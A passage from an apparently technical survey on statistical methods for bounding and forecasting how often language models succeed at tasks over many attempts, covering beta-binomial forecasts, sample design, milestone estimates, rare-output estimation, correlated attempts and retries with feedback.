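Fitting a straight line to the observed curve on logarithmic axes, the most common way to extrapolate, has the same weakness. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* lists further problems with it. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but the points on the curve all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. Some benchmarks don't follow a power law at all. If the unsolved share is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly, a line fitted at small N follows the large one. The small one determines pass@N at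 large N, so the forecast is too high. The paper reports that regression forecasts are often above 100%.

When the goal is an upper bound, forecasts of pass@N that are too low are more worrying than ones that are too high, which are wasteful but safe. Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed a method that sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to the number of tasks in each bin. In their tests on synthetic data, it estimated the exponent of the power law with about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line method. But when the later paper used it to forecast pass@N, the forecasts at large N were consistently too low. The binning gives the fitted distribution too heavy a left tail, and so too many nearly impossible tasks.

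### How accurate the forecasts have been

The same paper compared all three methods on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with three to six models for each. It used 100 to 200 tasks per dataset and took the true pass@N from 10,000 attempts per task. In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per task. The paper reports that the beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the true pass@N across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

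This comparison somewhat favors the beta-binomial model, because its attempts went mainly to the hardest tasks, while the other methods had the same number of attempts at every task. According to the paper, the benefit of this allocation is hard to separate from the benefit of the model on these datasets.

A simulation in its appendix does show a difference between the beta-binomial model and the binned method. With 64 tasks, four attempts at each and a target of pass@1000, the mean squared error was 0.000017 for the beta-binomial model and 0.030 for the binned method, equivalent to typical errors of about 0.4 and 17 percentage points. However, the simulated success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution with a = b = 1. The model's assumption about success rates was therefore exactly right, so the result shows only that the fitting procedure works when that assumption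 holds.

Singh and Singh ran a harder test of the beta-binomial model. They fitted it to exact histograms for 64 attempts per task, again derived from the 10,000-attempt dataset. These histograms have no sampling noise, so any error comes from the shape of the beta distribution. The table gives their results as pass@1000.

| Model and tasks | Beta-binomial forecast | Estimate from the data, with 95% credible interval |
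|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 91.3% | 93.4% (92.9% to 94.0%) |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 95.7% | 97.0% (96.6% to 97.3%) |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 27.7% | 31.9% (30.9% to 33.0%) |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.999% | 99.8% (99.6% to 99.9%) |

All four forecasts are outside the interval, and three are too low by 1 to 4 points. They are still good forecasts, far better than the range of 10% to 100% that the assumption-free certificate gave for CodeContests with 16 attempts per task. But the three low ones fail as upper bounds. For example, it would be wrong to claim from the CodeContests forecast that the model solves at most 28% of the problems in 1,000 attempts.

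The GSM8K forecast is too high because the benchmark has one very hard task. A beta distribution that fits the easy tasks has almost no weight near zero, where this task lies. The forecast unsolved share is one in 100,000, but judging by the data it is probably about one in 500. The error in pass@1000 is only 0.2 points, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted a lower bound on reliability.

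The estimates in the table assume that no task is strictly impossible. If the unsolved CodeContests problems are impossible, pass@1000 is 28.7% and the forecast is only a percentage point too low. Singh and Singh think this apparent agreement is partly an artefact of the convention.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested a more flexible model on reasoning benchmarks. They fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions, choosing the number with a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. For 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 attempts per task, they fit the mixture to a small subset of the attempts and compared its forecasts with direct estimates from all 80. With ten attempts per task, the average error for the mean of pass@1 to pass@60 was 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 points from plugging in the observed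 success rates.

The beta mixture has an advantage only when the evaluator extrapolates. For N up to n, the unbiased direct estimator was more accurate in every comparison, and Tironi and colleagues recommend using it there. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 16 and to no more than 80 attempts, so their results provide little evidence about forecasts for N in the thousands.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per request to elicit harmful answers and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. They report a mean absolute error of 1.66 points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction, against 12.04 for a baseline.

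### Tasks that may be impossible

The plain beta distribution implies that the model would eventually solve every task. Some difficulty models therefore add a parameter for the share of tasks with p exactly zero. Levi's does this with a cap on pass@N. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* includes a variant with a lump of probability at zero.

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues study a similar extension called zero inflation. They estimate the prior on each task's success rate from the results on all tasks, an approach called empirical Bayes, and test it on CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They find zero inflation particularly informative where many tasks have success rates close to zero.

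For an upper bound, the extra parameter is risky. Ten failures in ten attempts are almost as likely when p is 0.001 as when p is 0, so the data can't determine how many unsolved tasks are impossible. A fit that assigns p = 0 to many of them gives a low pass@1000, but the evaluator has then assumed what an absence claim is supposed to establish. The parameter is easier to justify when there is evidence besides the failures that a task is impossible, for example that it requires a tool the model doesn't have.

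Allowing more beta components rarely changed the fit in the tests by Tironi and colleagues, where the criterion chose a single beta distribution 95% of the time. Real difficulty may still not follow a beta distribution. With 30 tasks and a handful of attempts at each, the data rarely justify three more parameters, even if the true distribution has several clusters.

### Intervals around a forecast

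A forecast is a single best guess, so even if the model is right, the true pass@N will often be above it. An upper bound has to allow for the uncertainty in a and b. The three common methods all start from the fitted model.

The delta method measures how sharply the likelihood falls from its peak, which gives standard errors for a and b. It converts these into a standard error for pass@N, using the rate at which the forecast changes with each parameter. In the running example, the standard error for pass@100 is 13 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 40% plus 1.645 times 13, or 62%.

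Profile likelihood bounds pass@100 directly. For each candidate value, the evaluator finds the best-fitting a and b that produce it. The 95% upper limit is the highest candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.35 of the overall maximum. In the example, the limit is 67%. Equal difficulty has a log-likelihood 3.2 below the maximum, so it is excluded.

The parametric bootstrap simulates new evaluations from the fitted model. Each simulation draws 100 success rates from the fitted beta distribution, generates ten attempts for each and refits the model. The spread of the resulting forecasts shows how much they vary by chance. In the example, no task has more than one success in about 5% of simulations. The best fit in those simulations gives every task the same difficulty, with a and b growing without bound, and the software may stop at an arbitrary value or return an error. Since a one-sided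 95% limit depends on the most extreme 5% of forecasts, how the software handles these cases can affect the limit.

| Method | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 40% | 66% |
| Upper limit, delta method | 62% | 99% |
| Upper limit, profile likelihood | 67% | 96% |
| Upper limit, no assumption about difficulty | 87% | about 100% |

The delta method is the quickest, but it treats the uncertainty as symmetric, so its two-sided 95% interval for pass@1000 would extend to 105%. Profile likelihood intervals stay between 0 and 100% and handle a lopsided likelihood better, so profile likelihood seems the better default for samples of this size. Both methods rely on approximations that improve with the number of tasks, and 100 tasks with 12 solved is a small sample.

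Tironi and colleagues compute their intervals with the delta method and state its conditions. The model has to be correct, tasks have to be independent, and the best fit can't be at the edge of the permitted range, as it is in the 5% of simulations above. They also treat the number of mixture components as known, although they chose it using the data.

They tested the intervals for 20 models on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, with five attempts per problem. The intervals for pass@60 were 25 percentage points wide on average, and all 20 contained the direct estimate from 80 attempts. This is reassuring but not a strict test, because the intervals allow for the random choice of 30 problems from a wider population, while the direct estimates came from the same 30 problems. The intervals should therefore contain the direct estimates more than 95% of the time.

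With many tasks, the intervals become narrow and are less likely to cover errors caused by the model. In one example with 3,600 questions, again with five attempts each, the intervals averaged 2.7 points wide, or about 1.3 points on either side. The largest forecast error was 1.8 points, which is more than that margin, although the interval may have been wider at the N where the error was largest.

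Such an interval accounts for uncertainty about a and b but not about whether a beta distribution is the right family. More tasks therefore make the problem worse. In Singh and Singh's CodeContests example, the forecast converges to 27.7% as the number of tasks grows, and the interval shrinks around it. With enough tasks, a nominal 95% upper limit would be below the true 31.9% nearly every time. More attempts at a fixed set of tasks have the same effect. According to the revised version of *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, the forecast then converges to the value for the best-fitting beta distribution, which need not be the true pass@N.

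The error can be much larger than 4 points. In the earlier example, a model always solves 12 of 100 tasks and has p = 0.001 on the rest. If every sampled attempt at the hard tasks fails, the beta-binomial model fits the data perfectly with a success probability of 0 or 1 for every task. Its forecast for pass@1000 is 12%, with an upper limit of about 18% from profile likelihood, but the true value is 68%.

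A common safeguard is to fit the model to some of the attempts and check its forecast against the rest. With ten attempts per task, an evaluator could fit the model to the first five and forecast pass@10. A model that fails this test shouldn't be used to forecast pass@1000. The beta-binomial model would pass in this example, since five attempts and ten attempts both solve exactly 12 tasks. But the test covers only success rates that ten attempts can detect, and the pass@1000 forecast depends on rates a hundred times lower.

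Parameters fitted to one evaluation also can't be reused for another. Milletarì and Kundu note that the distribution of success rates depends on both the tasks and the agent, so changing either can change it. A value of a estimated for an older model, or for a public benchmark that resembles the private one, is a guess about the left tail of the new distribution. If the new model can occasionally solve some tasks that the old one had no chance of solving, the old value is most likely to be wrong for the hardest tasks, which determine pass@N at large N.

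## Choosing how many tasks and attempts to run

An evaluator planning a sample should first state the claim it has to support, including the number of attempts N, an upper bound b on pass@N, and a confidence level. For example, the claim might be that average pass@100 over a population of tasks is at most 10%, with 95% confidence.

The simplest design runs N attempts at every task, because the exact bound on the number of solved tasks then applies without any extrapolation. The number of tasks it takes depends on b and on how many tasks the model solves:

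| Limit on pass@N | Tasks needed if the model solves none | if it solves one | if it solves two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

Each task requires N attempts, so the example claim requires at least 2,900 attempts. The evaluator has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because adding tasks until the bound drops below b creates several chances for error.

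Assuming that no task will be solved is optimistic unless the model can't do any of them. If the true pass@100 is 5%, the claim that it is at most 10% is correct, but a sample of 29 tasks has only a 23% chance of containing no solved tasks. For an 80% chance of a bound below 10%, the evaluator needs about 200 tasks with 100 attempts each, or 20,000 attempts in total.

### What tasks buy and what attempts buy

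More tasks reduce the uncertainty about pass@n, where n is the number of attempts per task. More attempts per task extend the range of N that the evaluator can estimate directly. Singh and Singh stress that one can't replace the other. In the running example, even an unlimited number of tasks would leave the bound on pass@100 from unsolved tasks at 72%.

Suppose an evaluator can run 3,000 attempts and wants to bound pass@100. They could run 100 attempts on each of 30 tasks or ten attempts on each of 300 tasks, drawing the tasks at random from the same population. They can use the exact bound with 100 attempts per task, but with ten they have to extrapolate, using either the number of unsolved tasks or the number of tasks with exactly one success. The table gives 95% upper bounds on pass@100 for four hypothetical models, if each evaluation turns out about as expected.

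| What the model can do | True pass@100 | 30 tasks × 100 | 300 tasks × 10, from unsolved tasks | 300 tasks × 10, from single successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 12% |
| Succeeds 1% of the time on a fifth of tasks | 13% | 28% | 33% | 36% |
| Always solves a tenth of tasks | 10% | 24% | 76% | 24% |
| Both of the above, on different tasks | 23% | 39% | 82% | 47% |

If every attempt fails, the two designs give the same bound, because only the total number of failures matters. Once the model solves something, 30 tasks with 100 attempts each give a smaller or equal bound, and the attempts at a task don't have to be independent. With 300 tasks, the bound based only on the number of solved tasks is worst when the model always solves a few tasks, because that number doesn't show whether the successes were reliable or lucky. Counting the tasks solved exactly once helps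 distinguish the two, but the evaluator must commit to that bound before seeing the results. Using 60 tasks with 50 attempts each doesn't fix the simpler method, which gives 34% in the third row.

The 300-task design is better for estimating pass@10 and for finding rare tasks that the model can do. If the model always solves a tenth of tasks, the standard error of the estimated pass@10 is 1.7 percentage points with 300 tasks and 5.5 with 30. If the model reliably solves one task in 50, a sample of 30 tasks misses all such tasks 55% of the time, while a sample of 300 misses them 0.2% of the time. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a capability exists should therefore prefer more tasks.

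We can learn little about the easiest task from either design, because lowering the upper bound on a single task's pass@100 to 10% would take nearly the whole budget.

### Tasks that show up in N attempts but not in n

Tasks are hardest to plan for when their success rate is between about 1/N and 1/n, which is 1% to 10% for N = 100 and n = 10. Tasks below this range rarely succeed even in 100 attempts, and tasks above it usually succeed at least once in ten. The difference between pass@10 and pass@100 is largest at a success rate of about 2.5%, where the chance of at least one success is 22% in ten attempts and 92% in 100.

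A small pilot can suggest whether many tasks have low success rates. If most of the solved tasks have only one success in ten attempts, the main evaluation needs more attempts per task. Verine and colleagues propose a diagnostic called ΔPass, based on a fitted beta-binomial model, for judging whether more sampling is likely to help. They interpret it using the fitted prior, so it shares that model's weakness on the hardest tasks.

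Singh and Singh show that uncertainty can't be measured by estimating what share of the tasks still unsolved after N attempts lie in the band. In the 10,000-attempt dataset, with n = 64 and N = 1,000, tasks in the band account for 16% and 13% of the remaining failures in the two MATH cases, 100% on GSM8K and 1% on CodeContests. Yet the identified intervals are widest on MATH and narrowest on GSM8K.

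The invented benchmarks described earlier show the same thing. The band accounted for 45% of the remaining failures in every version, but with 16 attempts per task, the relative width of the interval varied by a factor of 28. A large share of failures in the band is therefore a reason for caution, but the evaluator still has to compute a bound even when the share is small.

### Sending attempts to the hardest tasks

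Running the same number of attempts on every task wastes compute on tasks that the model solves easily. Once the model has solved a task with a success rate of 0.5 a few times, the evaluator learns almost nothing new about its pass@100 from more attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* proposes an adaptive rule that gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. Ties go to the task with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties are broken at random.

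The paper supports the rule by calculating the best allocation for someone who already knows every task's success rate p. The calculation uses the plug-in estimate (1 - c/n)^N for the chance that N attempts all fail, where c is the number of successes in n attempts.

1. The variance of c/n is p(1 - p)/n.
2. A small error in c/n changes the estimate by about N(1 - p)^(N - 1) times as much.
3. The variance of the estimate is therefore about N^2 × p(1 - p)^(2N - 1) / n.
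4. To minimize the sum of these variances over all tasks with a fixed total of attempts, the number of attempts at each task should be proportional to the square root of p(1 - p)^(2N - 1).

The logarithm of p(1 - p)^(2N - 1) has slope 1/p - (2N - 1)/(1 - p), which is zero at p = 1/(2N), so the expression is largest there. For pass@100, tasks with a success rate of 0.5% should get the most attempts. A task with a rate of 5% should get about a thirtieth as many, and an impossible task should get none.

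The adaptive rule differs from this ideal on impossible tasks, where it keeps assigning attempts because none succeed. This mistake is reasonable for an upper bound, because the evaluator can't tell an impossible task from one with a success rate of 0.5%. The calculation assumes many attempts per task and applies to the plug-in estimate. The paper only conjectures that the benefits carry over to the beta-binomial model.

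In practice, the rule cycles through only the unsolved tasks until none remain or the budget runs out. How much this helps depends on how many tasks are solved early. With 100 tasks and 1,000 attempts, equal allocation gives each task ten attempts. If half the tasks have p = 0.3 and the rest are impossible, the solvable ones use about 170 attempts in total and each impossible one gets about 17. If the model instead always solves ten tasks and never solves the rest, each unsolved task gets 11.

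The paper's synthetic tests are consistent with this arithmetic. The rule had a clear advantage when there were many easy tasks and a few very hard ones, such as one task with p = 0.0001 among others with rates between 0.1 and 0.3. It had little or no advantage when most tasks were hard, as is usual when a capability is claimed to be absent. In the earlier simulation with uniformly distributed success rates, the rule reduced the typical error of the beta-binomial forecast from about 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It reduced the binned method's error more, from 17 points to 5.

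The standard methods don't apply unchanged when the number of attempts depends on earlier outcomes. If an evaluator attempts a task with p = 0.1 and makes a second attempt only if the first fails, the observed share of successes averages 14.5%. The direct estimator is biased for the same reason. The exact bound also fails in its usual form, because the number of tasks solved after varying numbers of attempts doesn't correspond to pass@n for any single n.

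The beta-binomial model can still handle such data, because its likelihood accepts a different number of attempts for each task and the allocation rule depends only on outcomes already in the data. But Singh and Singh warn that if the model is wrong, the evaluator must assess the allocation and the forecast together, and that extra attempts at hard tasks don't by themselves determine pass@N for large N.

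If the evaluator fixes a maximum of n attempts per task in advance, they can stop each task at its first success and the exact bound on pass@n still holds, because further attempts can't change whether the model solved the task within n. In the design with 30 tasks and 100 attempts each, stopping early on three tasks that the model always solves saves 297 attempts. But the evaluator no longer knows how many tasks would have had exactly one success, so early stopping doesn't work with the bound that uses that number.

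### Splitting a task into milestones

Sometimes the evaluator can't run anything close to N attempts, or the success rate is so low that no feasible sample would contain a success. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for these cases in 2024. One, the milestone method, divides a task into ordered steps, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step, and multiplies the steps' success rates.

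Estimating the success rate of each step separately can be much more precise. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent succeeds at each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task on average once in 10,000 attempts. With 400 attempts at the whole task, the chance of seeing any success is 4%. With 100 attempts at each step, the product of the four estimated rates has a standard error of about 60% of the true value, which is rough but usable.

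Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with measured success rates on ten tasks, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents. They ran 100 complete attempts per task and 100 attempts per milestone. The milestone estimates were accurate when a complete attempt counted as successful only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order. Under that rule, the measured rate was outside the 97.5% interval for only one task.

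Grading only the final answer, as a real user would, gave a measured rate above the upper limit for seven of the ten tasks. An agent can reach the right answer while skipping a milestone or completing the steps in another order, and the product of milestone rates leaves out such successes. In a scavenger hunt through folders, the milestone estimate was 39% and the measured rate was 79%.

Large N magnifies these errors. For the hardest task, which required modifying and running a simple program, the milestone method gave an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate per attempt, but the agent succeeded in 3 of 100 complete attempts. A rate of 0.3% implies a pass@100 of 26%, while a rate of 3% implies about 95%. Three successes are few, but even their one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.8%, which gives a pass@100 of more than 50%.

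### Milestones at which every attempt failed

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what can be concluded if an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. Its example is a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided attempts at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper".

After forty failures on a complete task, the 97.5% upper bound on the success rate is 8.8%. If the forty failures are instead divided equally among four milestones, the worst case compatible with them is a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, or 0.006% for the whole task. This bound is roughly 1,500 times lower for the same number of attempts, entirely because it assumes that the agent must pass all four milestones and that its success rate at each is no higher than the rate tested.

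The implications for a user who tries repeatedly depend on how much progress each failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at individual steps a user could make before the data no longer rule out a completion probability above 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is at least 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is ten. For a task with k steps, a success rate p at each step and a budget of B step attempts, the chance of completion is roughly B p^k when failures restart the task and (Bp)^k / k! when milestones are kept, provided these numbers are small.

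The number of attempts an evaluation needs also depends on whether the agent's progress is kept. For a task with four milestones, showing with 97.5% confidence that the completion probability over a million step attempts is at most 0.01% takes about 1,200 failures if progress is lost and about 16 million if it is kept. An evaluator should therefore find out whether a user could save the agent's progress before choosing the sample size. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that, as the permitted risk becomes small, the plan with the fewest attempts splits them equally among the milestones in stretches that the agent would rarely complete within the user's budget, and gives almost none to the rest.

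These bounds require that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, whatever happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the milestone tests don't check it. The bounds also assume that there is no alternative route to the goal, which the experiments by Højmark and colleagues give reason to doubt for many tasks.

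A shared cause can also make the product of milestone rates too low. Suppose the agent understands the task in 10% of runs, completing both of its milestones in those runs and neither in the others. Each milestone then has a measured rate of 10%, and the product is 1%, but the agent completes both in 10% of runs. An evaluator can partly check for this by running complete attempts on easier tasks of the same kind, where successes are common enough to measure their rate and compare it with the product.

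### Counting how much help the agent needs

The second proposal by Phuong and colleagues, expert best-of-N, is for tasks that the agent can't complete even in pieces. At each step, the agent produces several candidate actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns to them, and an expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses candidate number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

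Even if the top candidate is always right, this factor is 1/2, so every step at least halves the estimate. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task with eight milestones, in which the agent submits the number 1 and then doubles it repeatedly. The agent succeeded in 96% of complete attempts, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, the result of eight halvings. On another task, a calculation about freon quantities, the estimate was 0.2% and the measured rate was 91%. The method's estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured rates.

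These estimates came from only three expert-assisted runs per task, and the average excluded failed runs. But more runs wouldn't remove the halving. The method may still be useful for testing whether an agent can complete a task with help, but its numbers shouldn't be used as upper bounds.

### Estimates from output probabilities and extreme values

A developer with full access to a model can use more information than whether each attempt succeeded. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that an ordinary sample average can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from 10^-20. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which draws outputs from a modified model that produces the event more often and weights each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the modified one.

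Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to harmful answers. They modify the model's internal activations so that it refuses less, sample from the modified version and reweight the results. Their estimates were about as accurate as those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. They also show that such small probabilities matter when a model is sampled many times. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely output, but to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

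The modified model has to produce the same kinds of success as the original. If it rarely produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and a small sample may not reveal the problem. The method is therefore more reliable for a harmful request, where refusal is the main obstacle, than for a difficult hacking task that no simple modification makes easy.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also multiply conditional probabilities. They break a rare event into a series of increasingly extreme levels and estimate the chance of reaching each level from the one before. The levels come from a numerical score that must rise before the model succeeds, so a checker that returns only pass or fail isn't enough.

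Extreme-value methods extrapolate to more tasks instead of more attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each of a few hundred queries elicits a harmful output, then forecast the highest such probability among tens of thousands of similar queries. They convert each probability p to a score, -log(-log p). For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with the score at the high end, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

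The tests used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The forecast is useful for anticipating problems before deployment, but a bound that is too low a third of the time is far from a 95% upper bound. The forecast also depends on only ten queries and on the assumption that the evaluation queries resemble those users will send.

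## When attempts, checkers or tasks break the assumptions

The bounds so far assume that attempts are independent, that the checker is right, and that the setup and tasks in the sample match those in the claim. If one of these assumptions is false, the calculation still gives a number, but it may not be a valid upper bound. When the claim is that a model lacks a capability, the dangerous errors are those that make this number too low.

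### Attempts that share a seed, a cache or an environment

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attempts at a task in ten batches of ten, and all of them fail. If the attempts in a batch share a random seed, a cached response or a broken environment, each batch may have produced the same outcome ten times. The sample then counts as only ten independent draws, and the upper bound on the per-attempt success rate p rises from 3.0% to 25.9%. For a user whose attempts are independent, the upper bound on pass@10 rises from 25.9% to 95%.

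When attempts are partly correlated, statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect, which Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. For groups of B attempts, it is about 1 + (B - 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

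A common shortcut puts the effective sample size into the binomial formula. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model of the groups instead. For the 100 failures in ten batches, the two methods give these upper bounds on p:

| Correlation within a batch, ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the effective sample size | Bound from a beta-binomial model |
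|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The heuristic is conservative here, but both methods need a value for ρ, which cannot be estimated from a sample with no successes because the outcomes don't vary. It is safer to count batches instead of attempts, treating a batch as solved if any attempt in it succeeded. A batch is at least as likely to contain a success as any one attempt is to succeed, so an upper bound on the batch success rate also bounds the attempt success rate, whatever ρ is. If all 100 attempts ran in one faulty environment, there is only one batch, and the bound is 95%.

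Bay and Yearick derive the same formula for n attempts that are equally correlated with one another. The effective sample size is then n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under ten.

When some attempts succeed, dependence between attempts shows up as successes bunched together. If 100 independent attempts were run in batches of ten and three succeeded, all three would fall in the same batch only 0.7% of the time. Identical transcripts are an even clearer sign, and they can occur even when every attempt starts afresh. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that call software tools. Deleting a failed call and restarting from the clean context multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6, because a model that always chooses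 its most likely output does the same thing whenever it sees the same context. A clean restart therefore gives a new draw only if the model samples its output at random. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by giving each attempt a new seed and a freshly built environment, and by switching off response caches.

Tasks can also be dependent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that benchmark authors often write harmful prompts in families, from a modest number of templates. If the correlation within families is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 prompts and 3.4 for families of 25. For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the heuristic raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.1% for families of 10 and 1.9% for families of 25.

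### Retries that use feedback

The formula 1 - (1 - p)^N applies when every attempt starts from the same point. An agent that keeps notes, or reads the error message from its last failure, has a different success rate on each attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* excludes such cases from its forecasts, naming self-reflection, code repair based on execution results, and jailbreak prompts that adapt to earlier refusals.

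The most direct comparison of independent sampling with repeated attempts that use feedback is *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 16 models on seven benchmarks. Seq@K is the chance that a model solves a task within K attempts when it sees its previous attempts and gets feedback after each failure. On one benchmark, which tests reasoning from specialist material supplied in the prompt, independent sampling solved at most about 14% of the tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts with feedback.

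Their results also allow a comparison with the equal-difficulty ceiling on pass@5, computed from the first-attempt success rate:

| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Ceiling for five independent attempts | Solved in five attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 29% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 3.3% | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 16% | 30% |
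| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3% | 16% | 27% |

All five models exceeded the ceiling. The first-attempt rates are rough because there were only 30 tasks, and Yen and colleagues selected these configurations from a larger set. But even if Opus's true first-attempt rate were 9.5%, the highest value consistent with no successes in 30 tasks, the ceiling would be only 39%.

The gain on this benchmark depended on feedback that few users would have, because the critic, either a second model or the model itself, could see the grading rubric. Yen and colleagues measured the share of requirements failed by a first attempt that a later attempt fixed. This share was 73.8% with critiques informed by the rubric, 36.5% with independent retries, 36.8% with critiques written without the rubric, and 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed. Without the rubric, feedback therefore added almost nothing over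 retrying independently.

On two sets of coding problems, however, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its attempt had failed raised its success rate within five attempts by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent retries. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its code failed without being told. Network intrusion is probably closer to the programming case, because intruders also get error messages.

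The gain from independent attempts does not predict the gain from feedback. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between the gains from attempts two to five under the two protocols was -0.08. Other studies find smaller effects. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), agents received feedback from the evaluator and up to two retries. They succeeded on their first submission in 60% of runs with one model and 69% with another, and most of the runs that needed a retry still failed. *ReAPO* (2026) compared independent attempts at competition problems with pairs of attempts in which the model sees the checker's verdict on the first before making the second. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the pairs needed roughly 1,200 attempts to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts, about 1.7 times fewer. At very small budgets, independent attempts did slightly better.

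Seeing earlier failures can also make retries worse. In Gumaan's tests, once a failed call was in the transcript, the probability of repeating it instead of choosing one of three alternatives rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Yen and colleagues found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs were identical to the ones that had just failed. If a user's retries repeat failures like this, a bound that assumes independent attempts is higher than necessary.

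Yang (2026) claims a large effect of this kind in *Why Retrying Fails*. A coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software issues in one attempt and 81.2% in three. Yang calculates that independent attempts would have solved 98.6%, and he attributes the 17.4-point gap to failed attempts left in the agent's context. The gap is weak evidence for this, because 98.6% is the ceiling for equally difficult tasks, and differences in difficulty alone would leave an agent below it. Two other agents in his data retried from a fresh start and fell even further short, solving 49.5% and 44.1% of tasks in five attempts, compared with ceilings of 86.7% and 79.0%. His model matches the coding agent's result exactly only because he fitted its one free parameter to that result.

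Evaluators can detect learning from the order of the successes. If attempts are independent, successive attempts should solve a steady or shrinking share of the remaining tasks. Opus 4.7 solved none of the 30 tasks on its first attempt and five on its second, and Gemini 3 Flash solved one and then six. When a task is solved exactly once in two independent attempts, the success is equally likely to come on the first or the second, so the chance that all five of Opus's successes would come second is 1 in 32.

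If the claim concerns users who learn from failure, the evaluator can count a whole session, including all its notes and retries, as one attempt. Sessions that start afresh are independent, so the usual formulas apply to them. If a model gets one five-try session on each of 30 tasks and fails them all, its average success rate per session is at most 9.5%, and the bound for ten sessions per task is 63%. These bounds don't apply to longer sessions, because a model that fails in five tries with feedback could still succeed in 50.

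### Checkers that pass failures

If a checker wrongly passes one failed attempt in 1,000, then on a task the model can never do, at least one of 1,000 attempts will get a pass 63% of the time. False passes at a rate e create an apparent pass@N of 1 - (1 - e)^N on impossible tasks. An upper bound computed from such data still holds, but it may be too high to be useful, and a claim that the model has the capability may be wrong.

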